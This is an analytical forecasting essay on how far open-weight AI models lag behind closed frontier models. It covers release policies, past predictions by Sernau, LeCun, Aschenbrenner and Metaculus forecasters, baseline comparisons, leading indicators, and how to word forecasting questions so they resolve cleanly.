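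The indirect effect could be that Chinese labs publish less or that they publish more. Liability rules would discourage American companies from hosting Chinese models, so Chinese developers would lose users and license fees and have less reason to publish. But if Americans could not buy Moonshot's own service either, publishing might be the best remaining way to reach them. Support for American open models would reduce dependence on China only if it produced models closer to the frontier than Ergo.

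Lambert doubts that any country could stop open models altogether. Training a strong model costs little compared with serving one to millions of people, so if the US banned open models above some size, another country would eventually train and publish one. Even if open-weight models survive this way, they could lag closed models by more than three months, since a country that steps in later may be much further behind.

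The EU's AI Act gives developers a small incentive to release weights. Kitson notes that it exempts open-source models from some documentation requirements, unless they pose a systemic risk. The exemption is therefore least likely to cover the most capable models.

### Delayed and reduced releases

Many developers now choose something between a fully open model and a closed one. They may sell access for a while before releasing the weights, or release a version that lacks some of the paid model's features.

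| Model, 2026 | Paid service | Weights | What the developer held back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 3 | August 13 | image input, a mode without reasoning, built-in tools |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 23 | November 4 | some hacking ability |
| Qwen4-Max | November 16 | none | the whole model |
| Ergo | December 1 | December 1 | the fastest service, which needs Amazon's chips |

Moonshot followed the same pattern with Kimi K3 in July, when it opened the paid service and promised to release the weights eleven days later (Willison, 2026). A delay of ten to twelve days adds little to the lag behind closed models, but it gives the developer a short period without competition from other hosts.

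A longer delay would matter much more. If Moonshot had kept K3 closed until its successor was on sale, K3's weights would have come out on October 23 instead of July 27, and their lag at release would have been 183 days instead of 95. A developer that always publishes its previous model can still call itself open, while its open weights stay months further behind the frontier.

Some developers release weights but leave out features, and this difference does not show up in a lag measured on text benchmarks. The published Qwen3.8 handles only text, so a benchmark score for the paid version can overstate what people can download. MiniMax similarly released its H3 video model without some of the parts that improve the finished video, which it kept in its cloud service.

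Moonshot reduced K3.1 Pro's hacking ability because of the risk of misuse. It had found that this ability rose steadily during the later stages of training, partly because of security material in the general data and partly because of security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both from the published model's training.

The effect was modest, since the published model still solved four in five tasks on Moonshot's exploit-writing test and did much better than K3. Anyone with the weights can also train the model further on security material, which may restore some of what Moonshot removed. According to Сизов, Alibaba and Tencent have also added safeguards to their latest models, after incidents that raised concern about open-weight models and hacking.

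Moonshot's reasoning could affect the gap more than the trimming itself. The company says it does not want open weights to advance the frontier of hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro is still behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. It also argues that open models help defenders, for instance by checking old code that rarely gets a security review. If Moonshot treats that three-month lag as a rule, the cybersecurity gap will not close even if the company learns to build models as good as Anthropic's. Hacking ability also grows out of general programming skill, so a developer that wants its open models to lag in hacking may eventually have to limit their programming skill too, or release them later.

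## How past forecasts fared

Since at least 2023, people have predicted that open-weight models would overtake closed ones or fall far behind them. The deadlines for several of these predictions have now passed, and the measured lag has changed much less than the best-known ones implied.

### Predictions that open models would win

In early April 2023, the Google engineer Luke Sernau argued in an internal document that neither Google nor OpenAI could hold its lead over open models, according to Fortune (2023). Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the leaked text on May 4 for the research firm SemiAnalysis as *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"* and noted that they disagreed with it. Sernau wrote that the gap was "closing astonishingly quickly" and that open alternatives "can and will eventually eclipse" OpenAI unless it changed its stance.

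Sernau's argument was mostly about speed. Meta's LLaMA model had leaked in March, and within weeks outsiders were running it on phones and training chat versions of it for a few hundred dollars. Many used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which changes a model without retraining all of it. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights holds 16.8 million numbers. Instead of retraining them, LoRA can train two smaller tables, 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, which hold 65,536 numbers in total, and add their product to the original table. Such changes take little computing power to train, and people can stack them. Sernau therefore expected many people improving small models to outpace a few companies retraining huge ones.

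"Eventually" has no deadline, so the prediction could still come true. But by mid-2026 no open-weight model had ever held first place outright on a broad index, according to FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026), and a closed model still led in December. The reasoning has held up less well than the prediction, because the open-weight models that came closest to the frontier were not small models with many cheap changes. A company with billions of dollars trained Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 200 times as many as the 13-billion-parameter models that had impressed Sernau.

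Sernau's evidence came mostly from chat comparisons. In more than half of them, users preferred Koala, a $100 chat model from Berkeley, to ChatGPT or had no preference. Another cheap model, Vicuna, had supposedly matched Google's chatbot Bard, though Sernau called the evaluation "suspect". Its judge was GPT-4, a stronger closed model released in March that none of these projects claimed to match. Cloutier and colleagues gave older models harder tests, in mathematics, programming and general knowledge. Meta's Llama 2 70B scored about half as high as GPT-3.5 Turbo, even though it was newer and larger than anything Sernau discussed.

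Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on October 14, 2023 that open-source models would "soon become unbeatable". A question on Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, was titled *Is LeCun right that open-source AI will soon become 'unbeatable'?* and had a deadline of the end of 2025. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky was to decide whether open models were by then clearly more powerful or more cost-efficient. For a Yes, they had to fill the leaderboards or account for most of what businesses spent on running models. The question resolved No.

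One trader objected that the question could resolve No under these terms even if the claim was right in spirit, because DeepSeek's R1 had offered the best combination of price and ability when it came out. That is a fair point about price, but it doesn't support the claim about raw capability, since several closed models ranked above R1 within weeks.

Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a similar prediction in July 2024, writing that he expected future Llama models to become the most advanced in the industry (TIME, November 2024). He argued that Llama already led in openness, ease of modification and cost efficiency. In 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that Meta had struggled to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. By then Meta had also fallen behind other open-weight developers. Meta's failure is weak evidence about the overall gap, because Chinese companies kept open-weight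 models close to the frontier.

A narrower prediction about Meta came true. Manifold's *Will Meta release an open source language model that outperforms GPT-4* set a deadline of the end of 2024 and named three benchmarks for the comparison. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B scored 88.6 percent on the multiple-choice test MMLU, against 86.4 for GPT-4, and 96.9 percent on a set of school science questions, against 96.3. Meta did not report a result for the third benchmark, and the question resolved Yes without it.

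GPT-4's capability was fixed, but Zuckerberg's standard, "most advanced in the industry," rises as better models are released. If the lag holds steady, open-weight models will eventually match every closed model that exists today but never reach the frontier. Predicting that they will match a particular model is therefore different from predicting that the gap will close.

### The trend line that reached zero

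The most precise forecast of parity appeared in June 2026. *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) examined a chart circulating online that showed how many months open-weight models trailed closed ones on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero around December 3, 2026.

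On December 3, the lag was 93 days by Raschka's calculation on the Progress Index. The Intelligence Index would not have shown parity either. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5 on that index. Both Claude models had come out in September, so a closed model must have reached Kimi's level that month. That puts the lag on the Intelligence Index at two to three months on December 3.

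The date was unreliable because it depended on where the trend line started. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the same index to measure the gap on release days, and puts DeepSeek V3 9.8 months behind in December 2024 and GLM-5.2 3.4 months behind in June 2026. A line through those two points reaches zero in the spring of 2027, but if the line to GLM-5.2 starts instead at DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was 2.2 months behind in April 2026, it slopes upward.

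Dborin's post treats the trend line as a joke, then repeats the analysis on 18 separate benchmarks, where the average lag stayed flat at just under five months. The main exception was coding, where open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two. On most of the other benchmarks, the lag had grown moderately. The apparent trend toward parity therefore came largely from coding.

The flat line was the better forecast, because the lag on Raschka's measure also averaged almost five months while Kimi K3 was the leading open-weight model.

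### The prediction of divergence

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known prediction that the gap would widen. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024), he expected "far more divergence ahead" between the closed frontier and open-source models, and wrote that open source would have "a much harder time competing".

The reasoning went as follows:

1. Until recently, the leading labs published their methods, so anyone with enough money could follow the same recipe.
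2. The labs were running out of internet text to train on, and would need new methods such as reinforcement learning to keep improving.
3. They had stopped publishing, so whoever found those methods would keep them.
4. The resulting advantage would be worth ten or a hundred times as much compute, or more, unless the secrets leaked at once.

If the leader's effective compute grows 12-fold a year, the lag formula converts a tenfold advantage in methods into a lag of 11 months and a hundredfold advantage into 22 months. General measures of the lag in 2026 ranged from about two to eight months, depending on the test and the date. On Raschka's measure, the best open-weight models of 2026 were no further behind at release than Llama 3.1 405B was at its release in July 2024, give or take a few weeks.

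OpenAI released o1 within months of Aschenbrenner's essay. Reasoning models were much the kind of advance he had described, and OpenAI kept its method secret, as he had predicted. But DeepSeek released R1 about four months later, so secrecy protected the lead for much less time than he had implied.

The exception for leaks makes the prediction hard to refute, since a defender could count any quick imitation as a leak. In the essay's account, China might stay competitive because American labs would fail to protect their secrets. But even without a leak, a rival can rediscover a method once it knows the method works, or train on the leader's outputs.

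Two retrospectives judged the prediction wrong. In *How did Leopold do?*, Harris (2026) concluded in March that Aschenbrenner had not foreseen that open models would thrive. In *Situational Awareness*, a scorecard published in June, Edison (2026) marked "open source fades" as wrong because DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.7 Max were only three to six months behind the frontier. The two verdicts are not fully independent, since both writers relied heavily on Anthropic's Claude for the analysis. Qwen 3.7 Max was also a poor example, because Alibaba did not publish the weights of any Max model until August.

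"Fades" is stronger than what Aschenbrenner wrote in those passages. Edison acknowledges a narrower reading, that the very best models stay closed, which was still true in December. The commenter Nick Laing argued that the money flowing to the leading companies showed that investors believed in their advantage. Edison replied that companies can lead even if others catch up months later, but that Aschenbrenner's case for locking down the labs required them to prevent others from catching up. Edison would reconsider the verdict if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models, or if open-weight performance turned out to depend on distillation and closed labs found a lasting way to block it.

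Some evidence does support Aschenbrenner's forecast that the gap would widen. *How far behind are open models?* found that it had grown since January 2025, to eight to ten months on private benchmarks. A hundredfold advantage would produce a much larger gap.

### Was the lag ever two years?

In November 2024, the security researcher Carlini put open-weight models much further behind than current estimates do. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) invited readers to answer about 30 questions and compare their answers with events each year. In the question about open models, as reproduced in Manifold's *Delay from the best "closed-source" model release to it being reproduced*, Carlini put the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B at two years and called it "fairly consistent since GPT-2". Carlini then asked whether open models would fall further behind or catch up, so the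 two-year figure was a starting point for forecasts more than a forecast.

The starting point was too high. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. The higher figure may have come from counting from the end of GPT-4's training, 218 days before its release, which would give almost 24 months. But Carlini's question counts from the day the public can use the closed model.

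The same month, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models were about a year behind, after comparing the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of models released since 2018. TIME added that the gap could shrink further if Meta also published Llama 4. In October 2025, Epoch AI put the average lag since January 2023 at only about three months. Most of this drop must have come from a change in how Epoch AI measured the lag, so it doesn't show that TIME's suggestion was right. If open models had been a year behind until November 2024, the average would have been about eight months even if the gap had vanished the next day.

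Llama 3.1 405B shows how far the readings can diverge for a single model:

| Source | Llama 3.1 405B compared with | Time behind |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini | GPT-4 | 24 months |
| TIME | first version of GPT-4 | 16 months |
| a commenter on Manifold | GPT-4 Turbo | about 8 months |
| Raschka | first closed model with the same Progress Index score | 71 days |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | best closed model at the time | roughly level |

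A commenter disputed the premise of Manifold's question *Will open-source AI remain at least one year behind proprietary AI?*, arguing that the gap had not exceeded eight months since mid-2023.

The first two rows show how long it took to catch up with GPT-4, and the others compare Llama with newer models that it also matched. OpenAI had improved GPT-4 only gradually in the meantime, so one release caught up with more than a year of closed models. Carlini asked for the second kind of figure, counted from the earliest closed model as good as the open one. By that definition, Llama's delay was probably a few months at most.

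Raschka's constant scale does not show the dramatic narrowing that a reader would see by comparing a one-year lag in 2024 with a three-month lag in 2026. A single estimate cannot show a trend, so the 2025 essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”* was also mistaken to cite Epoch AI's one-year estimate as a sign that the gap was closing and that Aschenbrenner's prediction was failing.

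### What the crowd expected

Forecasting sites record many people's predictions before the outcome is known, which makes those predictions easier to score than essays. *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1* (RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison, 2023) asked Metaculus users in October 2023 about several years in turn. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025. Metaculus annulled the 2026 part before that date arrived.

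The forecasters did very well on the first part, giving No an average probability of roughly 94 percent, judging from Metaculus's published score. They did badly on the second. On December 27, 2024, five days before the date, Metaculus showed a probability of 15 percent for 2025, 25 percent for 2026 and 30 percent for 2028. They apparently expected open models to reach the frontier slowly, if at all.

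The Brier score, a common measure for such forecasts, is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting Yes as 1 and No as 0. A perfect forecast scores 0, and always saying 50 percent scores 0.25. The 15 percent forecast for 2025 scores (1 − 0.15)² = 0.72. Averaged with a nearly perfect score for 2024, the result is about 0.36, which is worse than saying 50 percent both times.

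A smaller group of 18 forecasters in a Metaculus tournament made the same error. They put the chance of a frontier open-source model at 20 percent if no AI won a coding competition in 2024. No AI won, and the question resolved Yes.

The forecasters who gave a 15 percent chance may have misjudged the definition of "frontier" more than the models. The question resolved Yes although no open-weight model had led the broad indices by then, so the resolution must mean that one was close enough to the top or led on a narrower measure. The forecasters had plenty of information about the models, since Llama 3.1 405B had been available for five months and DeepSeek had published V3 the day before. Questions about "the frontier" that don't specify a lag or a score leave room for this kind of disagreement.

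### Would "no change" have done better?

The simplest forecast, called persistence, is that the lag will stay the same. A more elaborate forecast is useful only if it is more accurate than persistence.

| Forecast | Date | Expectation | Outcome | Was "no change" closer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sernau | April 2023 | open models overtake | closed models still lead | yes |
| LeCun | October 2023 | open models soon "unbeatable" | No at the end of 2025 | yes |
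| Aschenbrenner | June 2024 | far more divergence | similar lag on public measures | yes, except perhaps on private tests |
| Zuckerberg | July 2024 | Llama leads the industry | Meta fell behind | yes |
| Metaculus | December 2024 | 15 percent chance for 2025 | Yes | no |
| Dborin's trend line | June 2026 | lag of zero | 93 days | yes |

Metaculus is the exception because its forecasters gave Yes some chance, while a forecast of "no change" from the previous year's No would have been another No. The comparison is unusually close for Dborin. The 3.4-month gap for GLM-5.2 in June was about 103 days, only ten more than Raschka measured in December, though the two figures come from different indexes.

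Raschka's release-day lags, which start at 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, allow a more direct test on one scale. The table shows what some simple rules would have predicted for three later models, using only the lags known at the time.

| Rule for the next lag | R1 (130 days) | K3 (95 days) | K3.1 Pro (64 days) | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 days |
| half the last one | 36 | 65 | 48 | 47 days |
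| same as the last one | 71 | 130 | 95 | 42 days |
| average of all earlier ones | 71 | 101 | 99 | 33 days |
| twice the last one | 142 | 260 | 190 | 101 days |
| one year | 365 | 365 | 365 | 269 days |

Predicting parity, a doubling or a one-year lag worked much worse than predicting no change. Averaging the earlier lags worked slightly better than predicting no change, probably because a single release can be unusually close to the frontier or far from it. Predicting a steady halving, which would nearly close the gap within a few releases, worked almost as well as predicting no change. With only three cases, the differences among these last three rules are too small to mean anything.

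The choice of models also matters, because Raschka names only some of the flagship releases. A persistence forecast that started instead from DeepSeek V3's lag of 9.8 months on the Intelligence Index would have missed R1's lag, on Raschka's measure, by more than five months. The starting date matters too, because the lag drops sharply whenever a record-setting open-weight model comes out. A persistence forecast should therefore start from the average over a whole release cycle, or compare one release day with another.

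Whether a forecast succeeded can also depend on how the gap is measured. Lambert forecast a steady gap of six to nine months, which looks too long on Raschka's measure but fits the US government's evaluations of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2.

Forecasts like Lambert's also get less attention than bold claims such as "unbeatable" or "no moat". Bold claims about a fairly steady quantity usually fail, so any collection of famous forecasts will make predicting no change look good. Edison points to a second bias, that scorecards favor concrete predictions because they are the easiest to grade.

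The biggest weakness of persistence is that it cannot predict a break in the pattern. All of these outcomes came before the February 2027 deadline for licensing overseas data centers, and nearly all came before AI had clearly begun to speed up the leading labs' research. Persistence did well from 2024 to 2026 partly because followers kept their main ways of catching up.

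## Indicators and forecasting questions

If the steady pattern breaks, the first signs will probably appear in chip supply, funding and policy. Benchmark scores will change some months later, because labs need time to turn compute into a finished model. The early signs are easier to misread than benchmark scores, since a lab can lose chips or investors and still find a way to keep up.

### Leading indicators

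Nobody publishes the compute ratio itself. The site that hosts Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* also has data on AI companies, chip sales and data centers. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* charts the quarterly capital spending of big technology companies. Company accounts are the best sources on open-weight developers.

| Indicator | Source | A rise favors | A fall favors | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
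| Compute ratio | Epoch AI, company accounts | a wider gap | a closed gap | 3–9 months |
| Funding of open-weight labs | accounts, news of funding rounds | a steady lag or closed gap | a wider gap | 3–9 months |
| Chinese labs' legal access to advanced chips | BIS rules and licenses | a steady lag or closed gap | a wider gap | about 6 months |
| Share of top labs that publish their best model | Hugging Face, company announcements | a steady lag or closed gap | a wider gap | up to 6 months |
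| Time between record-setting open-weight releases | Hugging Face | a wider gap | a closed gap | 1–3 months |

The warning times are rough. The compute figure allows time for experiments, a training run and preparing a release. The funding figure comes from Lambert. The chip access figure is the time from BIS's November 2026 rule to about May 2027, when the first models trained under the rule could appear.

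Training compute, which Epoch AI lists for many models, can partly substitute for the compute ratio. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, used about three times as much training compute as DeepSeek V3, released 16 months earlier. This growth of about 2.2-fold a year is well below the fivefold annual growth of frontier training runs. Moonshot's training compute grew faster, nearly doubling in the half-year between Kimi K2 and Kimi K2.5.

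Training compute is harder to determine for the leading closed models. Epoch AI gives no figure for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and its older estimates for closed models vary too much to establish a single ratio of closed to open compute. By its estimates for models released in the summer of 2025, GPT-5 took about 13 times as much compute as OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, while xAI's Grok 4 took about 100 times as much. Epoch AI calls both closed-model figures speculative.

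Moonshot plans to sell shares to the public, and its listing documents might allow the kind of estimate that Denain and Wu made for MiniMax and Z.ai. In the United States, State of AI Report's *Open Models Are Now Geopolitics* suggests watching Reflection AI, which raised $2 billion in 2025 to build open frontier models. Its first releases will test whether venture capital can support such a lab.

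One indicator is the share of labs that publish the weights of their best model. Four Chinese companies make a useful sample: Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai. All four were doing this in August 2026, but at most three were by late November, after Alibaba kept Qwen4-Max closed. On December 4, EconoTimes reported on a document attributed to DeepSeek that sets three release tiers based on how a model compares with the strongest open-weight model and the global frontier. If the document is genuine, DeepSeek may become less willing to publish weights as its models approach the frontier.

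The release interval is the easiest indicator to check. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights 100 days after K3's. If no open-weight model has beaten K3.1 Pro on the Progress Index by February 12, 2027, the current interval will also have reached 100 days, and the lag will be 164 days. One late release would be weak evidence of a wider gap, but two in a row from different labs would be much stronger evidence.

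### Lagging indicators

Benchmarks measure the gap directly, but only after the models have come out.

| Indicator | Source | A rise favors | A fall favors | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag averaged over a release cycle | Progress Index, Epoch AI | a wider gap | a closed gap | one cycle, 3–12 months |
| Average score gap | ECI, Progress Index | a wider gap | convergence, if the lag holds | one cycle |
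| Private lag minus public lag | *How far behind are open models?*, CAISI | a wider gap on unfamiliar work | a closed gap | several months |
| Open-weight models' share of customers' spending | Vercel | convergence | a lasting premium for closed models | weeks to months |

Convergence and a steady lag can both leave the average lag where it is, so only the score gap can tell them apart.

A wider score gap matters to users even if the lag stays the same. Epoch AI says that when it launched the ECI, a 5-point gain corresponded to being able to complete tasks roughly twice as long. At that rate, an 8-point gap means the best closed model can handle tasks about three times as long as the best open-weight model can. Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on September 1, 2026, which would mean tasks twice as long.

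Regular measurements of the lag are scarce. Epoch AI published its last two averages seven months apart. Forecasters can use the Progress Index to calculate the lag for any day, but it should not be their only measure, because a single index can mislead, as Dborin's trend line showed.

In mid-2026, open-weight models lagged closed models by about four months more on private benchmarks than on public ones. This estimate is based on 17 benchmarks and only about 110 data points, but the researchers published their data and code, so others can update it. If the lag on public benchmarks shrinks while the difference between the two lags grows, open-weight developers are probably tuning their models to known tests.

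Two coding tests in the newest Intelligence Index give opposite results on whether open-weight or closed models lead. Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model, beats every closed model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which developers can run themselves. On FrontierCode 2.0, whose tasks are private, Artificial Analysis found that no open-weight model scored above 28 percent, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 46 percent. The tests also differ in what they measure, since FrontierCode measures whether the maintainer of a software project would accept the model's change.

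### Forecasts that are still open

The most specific live forecasts date from the middle of 2026. FutureSearch used AI to estimate the chance that an open-weight model will top a major aggregate leaderboard in 2027. In July, the blogger scaling01 extended trend lines for Chinese and American labs in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

| Forecast | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
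| An open-weight model is the sole leader for at least 91 days of 2027 | FutureSearch | 13 percent |
| An open-weight model leads at all in 2027 | FutureSearch | 35–45 percent |
| Chinese models reach 161 on the ECI | scaling01 | March 7, 2027 (December 28, 2026 to June 18, 2027) |
| Moonshot reaches 161 on the ECI | scaling01 | December 23, 2026 (November 7, 2026 to February 22, 2027) |
| Z.ai reaches 161 on the ECI | scaling01 | December 31, 2026 (October 24, 2026 to April 21, 2027) |
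| Moonshot overtakes Anthropic on the Intelligence Index | scaling01 | February 2027 |
| Chinese models overtake American ones on the Intelligence Index | scaling01 | late 2027 |
| Chinese models overtake American ones on the ECI | scaling01 | never, on current trends |

FutureSearch's 13 percent is consistent with its other figures. It notes that the median lead on such leaderboards lasts about seven weeks. If a lead is equally likely to end on any day, about 28 percent of leads last at least 91 days. Multiplying that by a 40 percent chance of taking the lead gives 11 percent, and the chance of taking the lead a second time could add a little.

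Evidence since FutureSearch made its estimate suggests that the estimate should be slightly lower. The best open-weight model was then 9 points behind the best closed model on the Intelligence Index. Kimi K3.1 Pro came within 3 points in October, but it was 19 points behind on the index's new version after Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

The ECI dates contradict each other. If Moonshot reaches 161 in December 2026, Chinese models as a group cannot first reach it in March 2027. The March date comes from a trend line through the best Chinese model at each time, while the earlier dates come from a separate trend line for each lab.

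Moonshot may already have reached 161 on the ECI, scaling01's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview. K3 was level on the Progress Index with a closed model released 95 days earlier, apparently GPT-5.5. K3 scored 157 on the ECI and GPT-5.5 scored 158, so the two scales agreed closely. K3.1 Pro matched Claude Fable 5.1, which scored 164 to 166 on the ECI, so K3.1 Pro probably scores above 161 too. If so, Moonshot reached 161 by November 4, three days before Moonshot's 90 percent interval begins and four months before the central date for Chinese models.

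Predictions that open-weight models will overtake closed ones also depend on the index used. The trend lines on the Intelligence Index suggest that the gap will close, while those on the ECI suggest that it will last. Artificial Analysis has since replaced the version of the Intelligence Index that scaling01 used, so nobody can score the first prediction exactly as scaling01 made it.

Betting markets provide little information about the lag itself. In October 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond* gave a 49 percent chance that the gap on a set of science questions would be at most 7 points at the end of 2026. On Polymarket, where people bet real money, a popular question is which company will lead Arena's text leaderboard. Google's models held the top three places on that leaderboard on November 24, according to DeFi Rate, although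 Anthropic and OpenAI led the broad indices. A Polymarket contract on Mistral, which publishes model weights, had attracted only about $1,000 in bets when Struct recorded it.

State of AI Report also predicted that a major lab would return to open frontier models to win over the US administration. The prediction counts as correct only if the lab releases or promises a model at or near the frontier and explicitly links the decision to American competitiveness or policy. Neither of the obvious candidates clearly qualifies. Meta promoted Muse Spark Open as the most capable American open-weight model, but it was far from the frontier on Amazon's coding comparison. Amazon's Ergo came closer, but Amazon cited customer demand as its reason.

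### Writing a question that resolves cleanly

Many disputes about these forecasts come from how the questions are worded. A good question is worded so that people who disagree about AI reach the same answer from the same data.

The first problem is that indices change. The Intelligence Index was at version 4.1.1 on September 1, 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) released version 4.2 three days later, then 4.3, and version 5 on October 27. The last change alone widened the open-weight gap. A forecasting question can avoid this by naming a version, but the publisher may stop testing new models on that version or never test old ones on its replacement. Globaia, which charts AI progress, had to switch to the ECI in November because version 5 covered only the newest models.

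Epoch AI recalculates all ECI scores together as new results arrive, so an old model's score can change even if nobody tests it again. A forecasting question should therefore take every score from the same day. It also needs a backup source, because Epoch AI gives a model a general score only after the model has results from at least four benchmarks.

Questions based on a single benchmark can become meaningless. On GPQA Diamond, the gap was 8.3 points when the Manifold question opened, and traders have since reported gaps of 11.1 and 4.2. Artificial Analysis dropped the test from its index in September because the best models were scoring close to the maximum. If the best open and closed models all score close to 100 percent, the question will resolve Yes however large the gap is on other benchmarks.

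The measured gap also depends on whether a model counts as open-weight before its weights are released. Before the weights for Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out, Artificial Analysis listed it as proprietary on the model's page, but as an open-weight model with "weights not yet released" in its announcement of version 5. The gap was 12 points with promised weights counted and 26 without them. Raschka avoids this ambiguity by counting from the day the weights are public.

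In a forecasting question, the term "open source" is riskier than "open-weight" because, under a strict reading, the question could resolve No even if an open-weight model led every benchmark. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Lambert also doesn't count custom licenses such as Kimi K3's as open source.

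Forecasting questions also need a rule for ties. The Polymarket contract on Mistral pays out for a shared first place, while FutureSearch counts a tied day as half a day. The word "match" is ambiguous too, since it may or may not include the statistical near-ties that Epoch AI accepts.

Even a single model's score can vary widely with its effort setting. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 35 on the Intelligence Index at its lowest setting and 58 at its highest. Naming an older model as the threshold does not always remove the ambiguity. Metaculus' *Will there be an open-source LLM with the capabilities of GPT 4* resolved Yes, but Epoch AI scores the March 2023 version of GPT-4 four points higher than the June version.

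### One question rewritten

A vague version might ask, "Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1, 2028?" Metaculus used similar wording for a question that it later partly annulled. A clearer version would be:

*From July 1 to December 31, 2027, will the best open-weight model be less than 90 days behind the closed frontier on average, as measured by Artificial Analysis's Progress Index v1?*

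- A model counts as open-weight from the day anyone can download its full weights without individual approval, whatever the license. Promised weights do not count.
- A closed model counts from the day the general public can use it.
- For each day, find the best open-weight model and the first closed model with an equal or higher score. The lag is the number of days since that closed model came out, or zero if there is no such model.
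- Use each model's highest-scoring effort setting and the scores published on January 31, 2028.
- If the Progress Index no longer covers the leading models, use ECI scores from the same day, ignoring margins of error. If the ECI doesn't cover them either, annul the question.

The six-month average keeps a single release from deciding the answer. A question about one day could depend on whether a company uploads its files before or after midnight.

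Reaching the 90-day threshold would be a real change, since the lag averaged about 145 days while K3 was the leading open-weight model. If every new leader started 64 days behind, as K3.1 Pro did, open-weight developers would need to set a record about every 52 days to reach an average of 90. Forecasters could also give separate probabilities for a lag of less than 90 days, 90 to 210 days, and more than 210 days, which correspond roughly to a closing, steady or widening gap.

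### Two conditional questions

A conditional question is scored only if its condition comes true. It can distinguish between forecasters who agree about what will happen to compute but disagree about how that will affect the models.

The first tests the case for a wider gap:

*If Anthropic spends at least three times as much on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2027 as in the first half of 2026, while MiniMax and Z.ai's combined research and development spending less than doubles, will the lag average more than 210 days in the second half of 2027?*

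The 2026 figures are $8.9 billion for Anthropic and $614 million for the two Chinese companies. Someone who expects compute to determine the gap should give a much higher probability than someone who expects imitation to make up for having less compute. Forecasters should also answer for the case where the condition fails, because the difference between their two answers shows how much they think compute matters. If Moonshot starts publishing accounts, its spending would be a better test than MiniMax's and Z.ai's.

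The second separates convergence from a steady lag:

*If the lag averages 90 to 210 days in the second half of 2027, will the score gap on the ECI average less than 4 points over the same period?*

That would be half the average gap of early 2026. Yes is more likely than No if returns to compute flatten, and No is more likely if the frontier keeps gaining 14 points a year. At that pace, even a 105-day lag corresponds to about 4 points.
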